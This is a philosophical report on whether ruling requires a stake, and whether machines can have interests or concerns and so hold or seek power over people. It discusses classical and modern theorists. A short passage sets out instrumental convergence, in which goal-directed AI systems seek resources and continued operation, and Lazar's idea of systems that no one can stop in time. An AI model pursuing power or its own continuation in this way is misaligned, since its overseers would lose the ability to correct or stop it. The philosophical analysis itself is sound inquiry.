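# Does power require someone with something at stake, and can machines hold or seek it?

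## What power, rule and stake mean

In political philosophy and the social sciences, power is the capacity of a person, group or institution to bring things about, especially in what other people do. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether an AI system could come to hold power over people and whether it might seek it. One argument is that it could do neither. On this view, ruling is a relation between someone who commands and others who obey, and only a subject with something at stake can be the ruler. A machine has nothing at stake, the argument goes, so it can neither rule nor seek to rule. This report calls this the stake argument. Its premises come from different writers, several of whom were not thinking of machines, and a writer who holds one premise need not accept the conclusion.

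### Power to and power over

*Power to* is the ability to bring things about. *Power over* is a relation in which one party can get another to do what it would not otherwise do. A hermit who can fell trees and build a cabin has *power to* but no *power over* anyone. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) applies this distinction to AI and finds that the technology affects both kinds of power. Image generators give people with little artistic skill the *power to* make attractive pictures. A lender that uses an automated system to decide on loans exercises *power over* the applicants.

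Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects". The definition mentions no second person, so it fits "power to". Someone who grows the garden she planned has power in this sense. Power becomes a matter of degree, although Russell saw no exact way to compare people who succeed at different things. If two artists both want to paint well and to be rich, and one paints well while the other gets rich, there is no exact way to say which of them has more power. A landslide that closes a road has no power on this definition, because it intends nothing. A chess program is a harder case, because the answer depends on what counts as an intention.

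In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl wanted a definition of power over others that researchers could use to measure it. A bystander who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who gets traffic to turn off at a junction where most cars go straight ahead does have power over them. Dahl therefore proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The amount of power is the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance once his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over him in this matter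 is 0.98. Dahl added that A's act must come before B's response and that there must be some connection between the two.

Dahl pointed out that this measure does not depend on what A wants or intends. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request reliably makes the boy go swimming instead, the father has a negative kind of power over him. By the same calculation, a traffic light would have power over drivers, but Dahl excluded such cases by stipulating that the relation holds only among human beings. He granted that common speech extends it to other animate and inanimate things, but said that human beings alone gave him enough to handle. Within that limit, his list of possible actors includes offices, governments and nation-states.

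A machine fits most easily into what Dahl called the base of power, the inert resources that an actor uses to change what others do. But nothing in his formula rules out a machine as A, the actor who has power. He restricted the formula to people to keep the subject manageable, and he gave no argument about whether other things could hold power.

### Rule

Rule is the kind of power over others that lasts and works through commands people generally obey. The standard starting point is the work of the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that an actor in a social relationship will be able to "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that ability rests on. He defined rule (*Herrschaft*, or "imperative control" in the English translation) as the probability that a given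 group of people will obey a command with a given content.

In one of his examples, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them. It rules them only if its managers can give the other banks orders, supervise how they carry them out, and count on them to obey the orders because they are orders, whatever they contain. Rule in this sense requires only "one person successfully issuing orders to others", with no need for a staff or an organization.

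Weber held that every true relation of rule includes a minimum of voluntary submission, and so an interest in obedience among the people who obey. His definition does not require the ruler to have a matching interest. Under what he called legal authority, people owe obedience to an impersonal legal order, and they owe it to an official only as far as that order authorizes the command.

Weber's definition of action bears on who can rule. Power belongs to an *actor*, and in the book's opening chapter Weber reserved "action" for human behavior to which the individual attaches a subjective meaning. Action is social when, because of that meaning, it takes account of how others behave. A collision between two cyclists is like a natural event, but their attempts to avoid each other and the insults afterwards are social action. A flood may set off a migration, but by this definition it does not act.

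Machines also fall outside the definition. Weber used a machine as his example of an artifact, and he thought it could be understood only through the purposes of the people who make and use it. States and business corporations fall outside too, because he held that for sociological purposes only individual people act, and "the state" is a name for certain things they do. He was less strict about animals, since many seemed to him to understand commands and to react in ways that are not purely instinctive.

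These exclusions count less against machines than they may appear to. Weber was defining the subject matter of one science, said he did not want to impose his usage on others, and admitted that there is no sharp line in practice between meaningful action and mere reaction. Subjective meaning is also different from a stake. An official can understand an order and pass it on with nothing to gain or lose by it.

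### Three senses of stake

When theorists of power ask what is at stake, they usually mean for the party subject to it. Steven Lukes, whose *Power: A Radical View* (1974) is among the best-known books on the subject, defined power as A affecting B in a way that goes against B's interests. The essay *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes this definition and finds it too generic by itself. Lukes expanded it with three "dimensions" of power: prevailing in open conflict, controlling which issues come up for decision, and shaping what people believe and want so that no conflict appears. The last makes B's interests hard to identify, since B may sincerely want what suits A.

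Lukes has since relaxed the definition. In a 2025 preface printed in the magazine Circus Bazaar, he counts the capacity to secure other people's compliance as power whether or not it works to their disadvantage. He also writes that we attribute social power to agents, not to machines or algorithms, and that we "assume that their power advances their interests". This comes close to the stake argument, but Lukes presents it as something people take for granted and does not defend it. He doubts that AI models belong among the powerful because they lack the capacities of intelligent agents and cannot make independent moral judgments, and he does not mention that they might have nothing to lose.

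The stake argument is about A. A *stake* is what a party stands to gain or lose, but the word covers three things that are easy to confuse. A party has an *interest* when things can go better or worse for it. It has a *concern* when it cares how things go. It has *exposure to loss* when it can be penalized, removed or destroyed because of what it does.

When parents take a feverish infant's temperature, the infant has an interest in a correct reading, because her treatment depends on it. She doesn't care about the reading, since she doesn't know what a thermometer is, and nobody will punish or replace her over it. A neighbor who hears her through the wall and hopes the parents get it right has a concern, but the outcome won't change his own life and he is doing nothing he could be held to account for. The thermometer has exposure to loss, because the parents will throw it away if it turns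 out to be wrong, but nothing goes well or badly for it and it doesn't care about anything.

The separation is not complete. On some theories of well-being, a person's life goes better when the things he cares about turn out as he hoped, so the neighbor has a small interest after all. The objection that throwing out a thermometer is a loss only to its owners replaces exposure with interest, and the difference matters a good deal for machines. Operators can plainly switch off, retrain or delete an AI system because of what it does, but whether this is bad *for the system* is a separate question.

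### The argument and its rivals

With these terms the stake argument runs as follows.

1. Ruling is a relation in which one party commands and others obey.
2. The party that commands must be a subject with a stake.
3. Machines have no stake.
4. So machines cannot rule, and they cannot seek to rule.

The argument works only if "stake" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means exposure to loss, premise 3 is false of any machine that its operators would scrap for bad performance. If it means concern, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 is harder to defend, because a bored hereditary king who does not care how his reign goes still rules, by Weber's definition, as long as his subjects obey him. If it means interest, the king does have a stake, since his life can go better or worse whatever he cares about, and premise 3 then depends on whether anything can be good or bad for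 a machine.

Even with the meaning fixed, the second half of the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. People often seek what they cannot have, as the alchemists did when they tried to make gold. To get from "cannot rule" to "cannot seek to rule", the argument also needs the premise that only someone who cares whether he rules can seek to rule. The conclusion is also limited to ruling, which is only one kind of power. Weber's bank had power over its rivals before it could give them orders, so a machine that could not rule might still have power over people in some other way.

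It helps to ask separately whether a machine can exercise power, hold it, seek it, or be entitled to it. To exercise power is to use it, and to hold power is to be able to use it. A clerk who sends out eviction notices exercises power that a court holds. Power can also be held without being used. This case is central to republican political theory, which calls a person's subjection to another's uncontrolled power *domination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that, on this theory, a slaveholder who chooses to leave the people he enslaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he liked.

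To seek power is to act to get or keep it, as a losing candidate does without ever holding office. To be entitled to power is to have a right to it. A usurper has no such right, while a deposed president may still be entitled to the power she lost. Weber left the question of whether rulers are entitled to power out of his sociology and treated legitimacy as the probability that people will have the appropriate attitudes and behave accordingly. In that sense, a population could accept a machine's authority as legitimate even if the machine had no right to it.

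Some rival theorists think that power needs no holder at all, so they reject the assumption behind premise 1 that anyone subject to power is subject to someone in command. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate, meaning beings with a general ability to act intentionally on their beliefs and desires. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, among others, tie domination to people's unequal standing before laws, norms and customs. Gädeke holds that such systems dominate even people who face no particular dominator. These writers can agree that rule works through commands, but they argue that looking for the commander misses much of the power that people live under.

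Premise 2, that the commander must have a stake, draws its support from thinkers such as the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel and the sociologist Georg Simmel, in whose accounts the dominant party needs something from the other. Lazar gives a reason to reject this premise. He argues that a computing system may itself exercise power without being sentient if it substantially affects people and no one else effectively controls it, meaning that no one else can direct or stop it in time to matter.

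Those who think a goal is enough to seek power dispute the additional premise that the seeker must mind the outcome. They start with goal-directed systems, which select actions because they promote some outcome, whether or not the system minds it. They add the thesis of instrumental convergence, that very different final goals make the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation. If that is right, a machine could seek power without caring about it, but whether it could ever rule would remain open.

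Premise 3 is false if some machine has, or could have, interests or concerns of its own. Someone who rejects the premise for this reason can still accept that a ruler must have a stake, and will conclude that such a machine meets that requirement.

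## The case that a ruler must have something at stake

Most people who have ruled others wanted something from it, such as money, safety, glory or the good of their country. According to Premise 2, ruling requires such a want, so a party that wants nothing from the people it commands is not ruling them. The writers who give this requirement the most support disagree about what a ruler wants. Aristotle and Thomas Hobbes wrote of advantage, Hegel of recognition, and Simmel of a response from the other person.

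### Advantage

In *Politics*, Aristotle sorted governments by how many people hold supreme power and whose interest they serve. Rule for the common interest is kingship if one person rules, aristocracy if a few do, and constitutional government if many do. Each has a perverted form in which the rulers serve their own interest. The perverted forms are tyranny, which serves the tyrant, oligarchy, which serves the wealthy, and democracy, which serves the needy.

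Aristotle found the same contrast in the household. In his view, a master rules his slave primarily for his own benefit, and considers the slave's interest only "accidentally", because the master's rule ends if the slave dies. A father rules his wife and children essentially for their good. Aristotle compared the father to a trainer, who works for the people he trains. A trainer who joins in the exercises also gets fitter, but he would still be their trainer if he didn't. A helmsman is always one of the crew, so he benefits from a safe voyage, but Aristotle called this benefit accidental too.

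A ruler with no interests cannot rule in its own interest, so it could be neither a tyrant nor a master of slaves in Aristotle's sense. It could still be a king, because a king governs for the common interest and any benefit to himself is incidental, like the trainer's fitness. Aristotle's classification would therefore put a ruler without interests among the better kinds, as long as it governed for the common good. It might instead govern for the benefit of an outsider, such as its owner. The classification doesn't cover this case, though one could say that the outsider is then the real ruler.

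Aristotle also distinguished whether someone rules from whether he ought to. He described people who hold office but should not as "ruling, but ruling unjustly". Whose advantage a government serves determines what kind of government it is, while Premise 2 is about whether there is a ruler at all.

Another passage in the *Politics* gives stronger support to premise 2. Aristotle argued that a state exists for the sake of a good life, and that slaves and animals could not form one because they have no share in happiness or in a life of free choice. He also defined a citizen as someone who takes part in judging and holding office. These claims suggest an argument that he did not make himself: only a being whose life can be happy can belong to a state, and only members can hold office, so a being for which nothing goes well or badly cannot hold office. This gives a reason for tying rule to interest,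 but only in government among the members of a community. It does not cover a master, who rules people Aristotle excluded from citizenship, or a foreign conqueror, who rules a community he does not belong to.

Law is a further difficulty for premise 2. Aristotle concluded that good laws should be supreme, and that magistrates should decide only what general rules cannot settle precisely. One argument he considered for this was that any man is subject to passions. A law has neither passions nor interests, so if laws can literally be supreme, something can rule without a stake. A defender of the premise would answer that people rule *through* laws. Aristotle gives this some support by pointing out that a law can itself be oligarchical or democratic, and then it serves the wealthy or the needy just as a partisan magistrate would.

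In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asked how the gods spend their time. They have no use for money and no bad appetites to restrain, so the circumstances of practical action would be "trivial and unworthy" of them, and he concluded that they contemplate. Although the passage does not mention ruling, it suggests that a god would have no motive to govern. But if a god gave orders anyway and people obeyed, the god might still be governing. The gods are also a poor model for a machine with no interests, because Aristotle thought their activity the most blessed of all.

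The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), connected command and benefit much more directly. He wrote that a man commands when he says "Do this" and expects no reason for it other than his own will. Hobbes concluded that whoever commands "pretendeth thereby his own benefit", where "pretendeth" means "claims" or "aims at". His inference depends on the premise that what every man wills is some good to himself.

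Hobbes's conclusion that whoever commands seeks his own benefit depends on his claim that every man wills some good to himself. A parent who says "Put your coat on" may give no reason and still want nothing except a warm child. One can rescue the claim by counting the parent's satisfaction as a good to herself, but then "his own benefit" means only that the person who commands cares about the result. Hobbes would have shown this only for human beings, since his premise is about what men will.

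### Recognition

People benefit from ploughs and ovens as well as from servants, so the benefit does not explain what is special about another person's obedience. Hegel offered an explanation in a short, difficult passage on the master and the servant in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). He tells a story about two conscious beings to describe how such a being becomes sure of itself as a self.

When two selves first meet, each treats the other as one more object in its surroundings. Each is certain that it is a self, but Hegel held that a self fully exists only when another self recognizes it, so each depends on the other for this.

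To win recognition, each tries to prove that it is more than a living body and is not attached to anything, even life. It does this by trying to kill the other, which means risking its own life. But if one dies, the fight defeats its purpose, because the dead one cannot recognize the survivor.

In the outcome that lasts, one of them submits to stay alive, because he has found that life matters to him as much as being a self does. From then on the servant works on things and the master enjoys them. Before this, the master had only his desire, and things resisted it, but now the servant deals with that resistance for him.

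The master also has recognition, but it is worth little to him. He wanted an independent self to acknowledge him, and by winning he has made the other self dependent. Hegel called the recognition "one-sided and unequal" because the servant treats himself as unimportant, just as the master treats him, and the master does nothing similar in return. The servant, meanwhile, acquires a "mind of his own" through fear and work together. The fear of death has shaken everything in him that seemed fixed, and he sees his own activity take a lasting form in the things he shapes.

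In Hegel's story, risking one's life proves one's independence, and he wrote that freedom comes only through that risk. Others may recognize someone who has never risked his life as a person, but he has not reached the same independence. Only a being with something to lose can give this proof. Just as a gambler shows no nerve by betting worthless counters, a machine with nothing to lose could not prove its independence by risking deletion. This is the best support Hegel offers for the stake argument, and having a stake here means being exposed to a loss and minding it.

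Yet the one who cares least about staying alive becomes the master. The more a being cares about its survival, the more easily another can frighten it into obedience, and a machine completely indifferent to loss would look to an opponent much like a resolute master. A defender of premise 2 can reply that the master has overcome a fear that the machine never had. That difference is real, but the servant cannot see it and it does not affect why he obeys. If it determines who is master, two parties could get the same obedience for the same reasons while only one of them ruled.

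Hegel also probably did not intend the passage as a definition of rule. It describes how recognition becomes unequal when two selves fight for it. Someone who inherits an estate and its servants is their master without having fought anyone. An article on Cambridge University Press's blog expresses doubt that Hegel's interest in the *Phenomenology* was historical, and adds that he did not think of capital and labor as lord and servant.

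Hegel had earlier described lordship without a fight to the death. In the older text, quoted in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Hegel-by-HyperText Resources*, two living individuals meet whose "power of life is unequal", and the stronger is related to the weaker "as cause". Hegel thus introduced lordship as a matter of superior strength, and did not then think a master had to risk his life to become one. He called the stronger one "indifference", which Andy Blunden (2007), in a commentary on the text, takes to mean someone who does not care about the laws and property rights that govern everybody else. But Hegel also used the word in a technical sense, for something in which all particular characteristics cancel out, so it does not show that the master has no stake.

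However he became master, the master is disappointed because he wants from the servant something that only an independent being could give. Andrew Sabl (2001), in *False Frankensteins*, found the same problem in people's relations with computers. He saw computers as perfect slaves rather than masters, since they have no will and carry out their tasks without initiative or rebellion. He argued mainly that the real danger is what owning such slaves does to their users' characters. Like Hegel's lord, the user who clicks "sort" enjoys a result without learning how the work is done, and knows less about sorting than a clerk with a pile of cards.

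Sabl then pointed out that people want both unquestioning obedience and companionship from a computer, and that a machine intelligent enough to be a companion would be too intelligent to obey without question. He was writing about programs that could not keep up a conversation, and his confidence that computers lack initiative reflects the limits of those programs. But the conflict between the two wishes does not depend on how capable the programs are. It concerns what masters want, and leaves open whether a party that wanted nothing could be a master.

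### A response

Simmel claimed in *The Sociology of Georg Simmel* that hardly anyone wants simply to determine what another person does; people want their influence to affect them in return. Even someone who desires power for its own sake gets his satisfaction from seeing what another person does or suffers as the product of his own will.

Simmel considered this a rudimentary case and compared it to a sculptor with a statue, because the dominator mostly gets back an awareness of his own power. But he still takes some interest in the other person, whose inner resistance he wants to break. If the other person matters to him only as a means to some further purpose, Simmel said, there is no more of a social relation between them than between a carpenter and his bench.

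Power also depends on the person who obeys. A tyrant who threatens to hang deserters relies on his soldiers' wish to stay alive. They are free to disobey, but they are unwilling to be hanged for it. In Simmel's view, only direct physical force takes this freedom away, so a guard who orders a prisoner into a cell has a different relation to him than a guard who carries him there. Followers also influence their leaders. Simmel quoted a German party leader who said he had to follow his followers because he was their leader, and noted that journalists have to guess what their readers want to hear before they can lead them.

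Simmel argued in *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology* (1896) that nobody would go to the trouble of gaining or keeping a superior position that brought no "advantage or enjoyment". He added that when one person rules a great many, the ruler puts his whole personality into the relation, while each subject puts in only a part of theirs.

This is a plausible account of why people seek superiority, but premise 2 needs more, because a ruler may lack the motives that make people want to rule. Few people would take up smoking if they expected no pleasure from it, yet a man who no longer enjoys his cigarettes may still smoke. Similarly, someone may inherit a position he would never have tried to win, or keep one out of habit after it has stopped giving him anything.

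Simmel's own examples include some of the hardest cases for premise 2. He recognized that people can be subordinate to an impersonal principle, such as a law, as well as to a person or a group. Even the most miserable slave can have some effect on his master, but nobody can affect a law that way by being subject to it, so there is no direct interaction. Simmel thought that many modern people find this more dignified than serving a person. He wrote that an American girl would work in a factory without feeling humiliated but would feel degraded as a family's cook. His other example was conscience, which people feel as a command that seems to come from no human power.

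He also described people who are subordinate through an object. Russian serfs belonged to the land, and their lord could sell them only along with it. A worker who acquired his house through his factory may be unable to quit without losing the house. These examples do little to weaken premise 2, because a landowner or employer with interests of his own still gives the orders.

Principles are more troublesome because they can change the nature of command. In Simmel's account, the head of an ancient household at first decided everything by whim and for his own advantage, but later came to see himself as the family's agent and gave orders only in its name. A ruler who makes a law also puts himself under it, and when the Great Elector of Brandenburg imposed a head tax, he paid it himself. In modern industry the manager directs the worker, but both serve an economic process, and Simmel thought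 that the manager gives orders because the process requires them. In each case a person still gives the order, but his own interests no longer explain it.

Simmel also replied that principles of this kind usually grow out of the real power of particular people or of society, so someone's wants lie behind them. But he described a later stage at which people have lost all sense of that origin and follow the norm for its own sake. A defender of premise 2 can say that these people obey something without having a ruler, which is consistent because "subordination" is a broader word than "rule". It also means that a great deal of obedience happens without a ruler.

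### Ruling and merely causing

None of these writers stated the best argument for premise 2, but we can put it together from what they said. A flood can empty a town, and so can a king who orders everyone out. Unlike the flood, the king addresses people who could refuse, and he tells them what he wants them to do. He therefore wants something from their obedience, perhaps to keep them safe or to use their houses for his soldiers. If whatever produced the order wanted nothing, nobody has ruled the townspeople. They have left because of some words, much as they might have left because of the water.

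The view that a ruler must have something at stake fits some cases well. If a parrot says "Sit down" and a startled guest sits, the parrot does not rule the guest, and it doesn't care whether he sits. But the parrot also doesn't understand the words, and nobody would obey it twice. Weber's definition of rule already excludes the parrot, because it requires that people can be expected to obey. Defenders of the view still have to show that lacking a stake is enough by itself to prevent something from ruling.

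The republican philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, instead requires the dominating party to know that it has the means to interfere with someone. An agent without this knowledge is not really able to interfere, and so does not dominate. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. If she knows that she could, she dominates him even if she lets him say what he likes, and even if she does not care what he says.

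Pettit compares his view with that of Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper complaint is about subordination, or having an inferior standing. Kolodny holds that greater power subordinates someone if the stronger party exercises or endorses it, or if the weaker party submits to it. Any one of these is enough, and only endorsement depends on an attitude of the stronger party. Kolodny also restricts subordination to individual, natural persons, which would exclude machines. According to Pettit, he does so because ranking a person below a collective body would be a category mistake, a reason unrelated to stakes. Domination and subordination are close to rule but not the same as it, and neither account requires the powerful party to want anything from the weaker one.

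The difference between ruling and causing might also lie with the people who obey. They follow an order because it is an order, whereas people flee a flood because of the water. Suppose a garrison holds its post for a month because it received a written command, which a clerk had written to practice his handwriting and sent by mistake. The soldiers obey in earnest and could refuse, unlike people fleeing a flood, even though nobody wanted them to stay.

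A defender of premise 2 has a good answer to this, which is that the soldiers mistakenly believe the page expresses what some commander wants. A prisoner may likewise believe that someone is watching him from an empty guardhouse. The opponent will say that an empty guardhouse can keep prisoners in line for years. Both are right about the example, but they disagree about whether ruling is only an effect on the people who obey or also requires someone who wants their obedience.

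Even if it does need somebody, "want" could mean either that the ruler cares whether people obey or only that the ruler is trying to get them to. The argument supports premise 2 only in the first sense, because someone can try to bring something about without having a stake in it.

### A dying king, a selfless regent and a bored official

Suppose a king with a few hours to live orders his lords to crown his niece. He is ruling when he gives the order, but he has almost no exposure to loss, because there is little anyone could still do to him. He has an interest in the coronation only if events after a person's death can make that person's life go better or worse. Philosophers disagree about that, and it would be odd if they had to settle it before anyone could say whether he was ruling. He does have a concern, because he cares very much who succeeds him.

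A regent governs on behalf of a six-year-old king until he comes of age. She takes no salary, no one has the authority to dismiss her, and her own life would be going just as well if she had stayed at home. She is like Aristotle's trainer when he does not join in the exercises. Hobbes would have to say that she is pursuing some good to herself, and Simmel that she enjoys doing her duty. Both replies are possible, but they stretch "good" and "enjoyment" to cover everything a person cares about. She plainly cares about the child and the kingdom, and that explains why she wants the nobles to obey her.

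The official is a market inspector who orders the stallholders to close at six but does not care whether they do. According to Simmel, the real consequences of an agent's actions fall on the person he acts for, and they reach the agent only if that person has some power over him. Simmel thought that this leaves agents room for cruelty, pedantry or neglect. The inspector fits this description well, because his superiors have stopped checking his work and will pay him whatever happens. He has interests, as any living person does, but none of them depends on closing time. The stallholders still close at six, even though he has no concern about it and nothing to lose if they stay open.

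Requiring only interests of some kind is one way to save premise 2, but it gives up the argument that made the premise attractive. The king, the regent and the inspector all pass this test, and a machine for which nothing could go well or badly would fail it. But we cannot infer what the inspector wants from the stallholders from his interest in a warm dinner, so that interest cannot be what distinguishes his orders from the ringing of a church bell that happens to send them home.

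A better answer is that the inspector exercises power that others hold. Simmel said that officials owe their superiority over citizens entirely to the principle they represent. Here the principle is a rule that the town council made because it wanted quiet evenings, so it is the council that wants something from the stallholders' obedience. On this version of premise 2, someone in the chain of command must care whether people obey, but it need not be the one who gives the orders. A machine with no concerns could then do the inspector's job but not the council's.

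But the council's members may die and their successors may never think about the market, while the inspector keeps ordering the stalls to close at six because the rule is in his book. If rule requires someone who cares, the market lost its ruler at some point in those years, although the stallholders noticed nothing. Otherwise, either someone still rules them or they live under what the political theorist Hannah Arendt called rule by nobody.

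## Whether anything can be at stake for a machine

If someone in the chain of command has to care whether people obey, a machine could fill that role only if something can matter to it. According to premise 3 of the stake argument, nothing can. Machines are exposed to loss, so the dispute is over whether they have interests, which would make deletion bad for them, or concerns, which would make them mind being deleted.

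### Staying alive

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher, made one case for the premise in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), starting from what it takes to be alive. Unlike a stone, a living thing lasts only by taking in new matter and getting rid of the old, and it dies if it stops. Jonas concluded that an organism has to achieve its own existence from moment to moment, and that its existence is therefore a concern to it. Hverven (2021) describes this as a reading of metabolism in terms of "freedom, self-concern, and intrinsic purpose". The organism is free in that it doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter, but this freedom comes with a constant need for new matter.

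Jonas directed the argument against cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of systems that seem to control themselves. Some of its founders called a torpedo that homes in on a ship purposeful because it senses how far off course it is and corrects itself. Jonas answered that the torpedo serves the purpose of the crew who fired it and has no interest of its own in hitting the ship. A fox chasing a rabbit also senses and corrects its course, but it does so because it is hungry. Jonas thought the cyberneticists' account of purpose included sensing and movement but left out hunger.

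He was right that feedback alone doesn't give a device a purpose of its own, but it is harder to show that metabolism does. A candle flame also lasts only by taking in fuel and oxygen and giving off waste, yet nobody thinks a flame is concerned about going out.

Jonas's answer to this, according to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), was that the reality of purpose rests on phenomenology, the study of experience from the point of view of whoever has it, and not on scientific explanation. Each of us knows from the inside what it is to be a living body with needs, so we can recognize need in other living things. We have no such reason to see need in a flame. But this answer also makes the case against machines less secure. If the evidence for concern comes from inside, an outside observer can judge a machine only by its unlikeness to us, and a bacterium is also very unlike us, except that it is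 alive.

### Self-production, precariousness and adaptivity

Researchers who take the *enactive* approach, which treats the mind as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings, have tried to specify what an organism has that a flame lacks. They started from *autopoiesis*, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced. In a cell, chemical reactions build a membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A flame gives off the heat that keeps it burning, but it doesn't build its own parts or a boundary.

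Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the later work as extending this theory, and perhaps even departing from it. One added idea is *precariousness*, which means that the parts would decay if the activity of the whole did not keep renewing them. Another is *adaptivity*. An adaptive system monitors its self-production and regulates it according to whether conditions are improving or deteriorating (Thompson 2011).

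Thompson argues that producing itself is not enough to give a cell purposes; it must also be adaptive. A cell that merely produced itself could not register that it was doing badly. Adaptive bacteria can, and they swim toward higher concentrations of sucrose because, in Thompson's words, sucrose "for them is food and more of it is better than less". Sucrose is food only because there are organisms that can live on it. On this account, bacteria have an interest in finding sugar, whether or not they feel anything.

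Machines meet these conditions unevenly:

- **Self-production** requires a system to make the parts that do the making. Computers do not do this. A factory makes their chips, and technicians replace the ones that fail.
- **Precariousness** requires the parts to break down unless the system keeps working. A laptop that has spent a month in a drawer starts up again when someone charges it, but a mouse that has spent a month without food does not. A computer's working memory is a partial exception, because it loses its contents unless the circuits keep refreshing them. But refreshing the data does not rebuild the chip.
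- **Adaptivity** requires a system to sense its own condition and respond before the condition becomes critical. Many machines do something like this, such as a phone that dims its screen when the battery is low. But Thompson's condition is about regulating self-production, and the phone does not produce itself.

On this account, present machines have no interests, but engineers could in principle build machines that do. None of the three conditions requires carbon or cells. A machine would meet them if it continually made its own parts out of materials that would otherwise fall apart, and steered itself toward circumstances that helped it do so.

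It is less clear that meeting these conditions is enough for something to be at stake. Varela and the biologist Andreas Weber interpreted an organism's self-maintenance as self-affirmation, meaning that it values its own existence by keeping itself going. Barrett questions whether precariousness supports this interpretation. A bacterium in strong brine has to leave to stay alive, but it doesn't follow that staying alive is good for it or that it values its life.

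Barrett's doubt is strongest against the claim that the bacterium values anything. It is weaker against the more modest claim that things can go better or worse for the bacterium, since most people would say that sugar is good for a bacterium much as rain is good for a tree. The enactive account captures a real difference between this and the way people would say oil is good for an engine. Oil is good for the engine only because somebody wants to drive, whereas sugar helps the bacterium keep itself in existence whether or not anyone has a use for the bacterium.

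### Not giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) said that computers don't give a damn. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, he argued that some of what people say makes sense only to someone who knows how guilt, shame or embarrassment can diminish a person, and that computers have no sense of self that could grow or shrink in this way. His example was an anecdote that nobody could translate properly into German without understanding why it was embarrassing.

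Language models now translate such anecdotes competently. Either they have the sense of self that Haugeland thought translation required, or translation does not require it. The second explanation is much simpler, and if it is right, the translation test was never evidence of whether a machine cares about anything. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview published in Eurozine, Haugeland said that he had tried to explain why early language programs failed, whereas the philosopher John Searle argued that they would have understood nothing even if they had worked beautifully. Defending Haugeland's conclusion now requires an argument that, like Searle's, does not depend on the programs' mistakes.

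The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made an argument of that kind in a Cambridge lecture, *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* (Boden, 2018). She said that people care about things because they have needs, which are widely shared. Their goals vary, but they accept a goal only in relation to their needs. She argued that computers have no needs, so they cannot care and have "no real goals either". She concluded that people and AI systems cannot truly collaborate, and that decisions about things that matter require human judgment. The second conclusion is about who should make those decisions, and a machine might still make them.

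Boden also applied the argument to power. When people asked whether robots would take over society, she answered that "they certainly won't want to", according to the New York Times obituary *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). A computer's goals, she wrote, are "empty of feeling". In *Robot says* (2018), an essay adapted from her lecture, she compared AI systems with John Marcher, the hero of a Henry James story, who is convinced that something sets him apart from everyone else. The difference is that no other person has ever really mattered to him, and in this he resembles AI systems, to which nothing matters.

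The comparison is less close than it looks, because Marcher cares a great deal about himself and his fate. He also has the ordinary human needs for food and company, but they do not make him care about his devoted friend. So even if caring requires needs, a being can have needs and still not care about the people around it.

Boden's argument also combines two claims, that computers lack needs and that they lack feeling, and one could be true without the other. If a need is only something a system must have to keep working, then a robot needs electricity. If a need must also be felt, then a tree has no needs, and the argument depends entirely on computers' lack of feeling. Boden could reply that the need for electricity belongs to the robot's owner, as Jonas said of the torpedo's purpose. This is plausible for a vacuum cleaner, but it would be less plausible for a machine that maintained itself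 after its owner had died.

Other writers objected to Boden's confidence about the future. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world* includes a response from the psychiatrist David Silbersweig, who accepted the contrast between human drives and programmed goals. He argued, however, that if subjective experience arises from biological and functional mechanisms, a non-human system might have some version of it, though he admitted this would be hard to verify. A 2018 post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities agrees that no current computer has anything really the same as human motivation, but objects that Boden did not explain why human motives are special or why computers could never have them. These replies give no reason to think that any machine cares, but they do show that Boden was describing the computers she knew and needed more support to claim that no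 computer can have needs.

In *Computers that want things*, published in the *London Review of Books*, Meek (2025) took a position between hers and her critics'. He described AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as playing because its makers told it to, without wanting to play or caring whether it won. He thought chatbots lack concern as a rock does, not as an indifferent person does. But he expected this to change, because a machine that matched human abilities in general would need initiative, and he did not see how it could have initiative without some form of desire. If he is right, anyone who expects such machines cannot be sure that they will want nothing.

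### Will and mathematics

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reached a conclusion like Boden's by a different argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Smith told Dormehl (2022), in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that a machine cannot have a will, so it cannot have an evil will, and there is therefore nothing to fear from it. He said people can still fear machines as they fear guns, but the danger then comes from whoever is using them.

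The last step needs more support, because things without an evil will, such as avalanches, can still do harm. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, who also doubts that computers will acquire general intelligence, has replied that they may still rule the world. But the claim about will is the one that bears on premise 3. According to Thomson (2023), in *Where this is no will there is no way*, Landgrebe and Smith hold that machines will never have anything like a human will "for mathematical reasons". They did not defend the claim by examining what wanting involves.

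Those reasons belong to a second, much broader argument, which Smith called the most compelling in the book. The argument is that every AI system is mathematical and nobody can model consciousness, will or intelligence mathematically, so machines cannot emulate them. Landgrebe explained that replicating a brain would require equations for everything its molecules do, and that biologists do not have such a model of even the most primitive bacterial cell.

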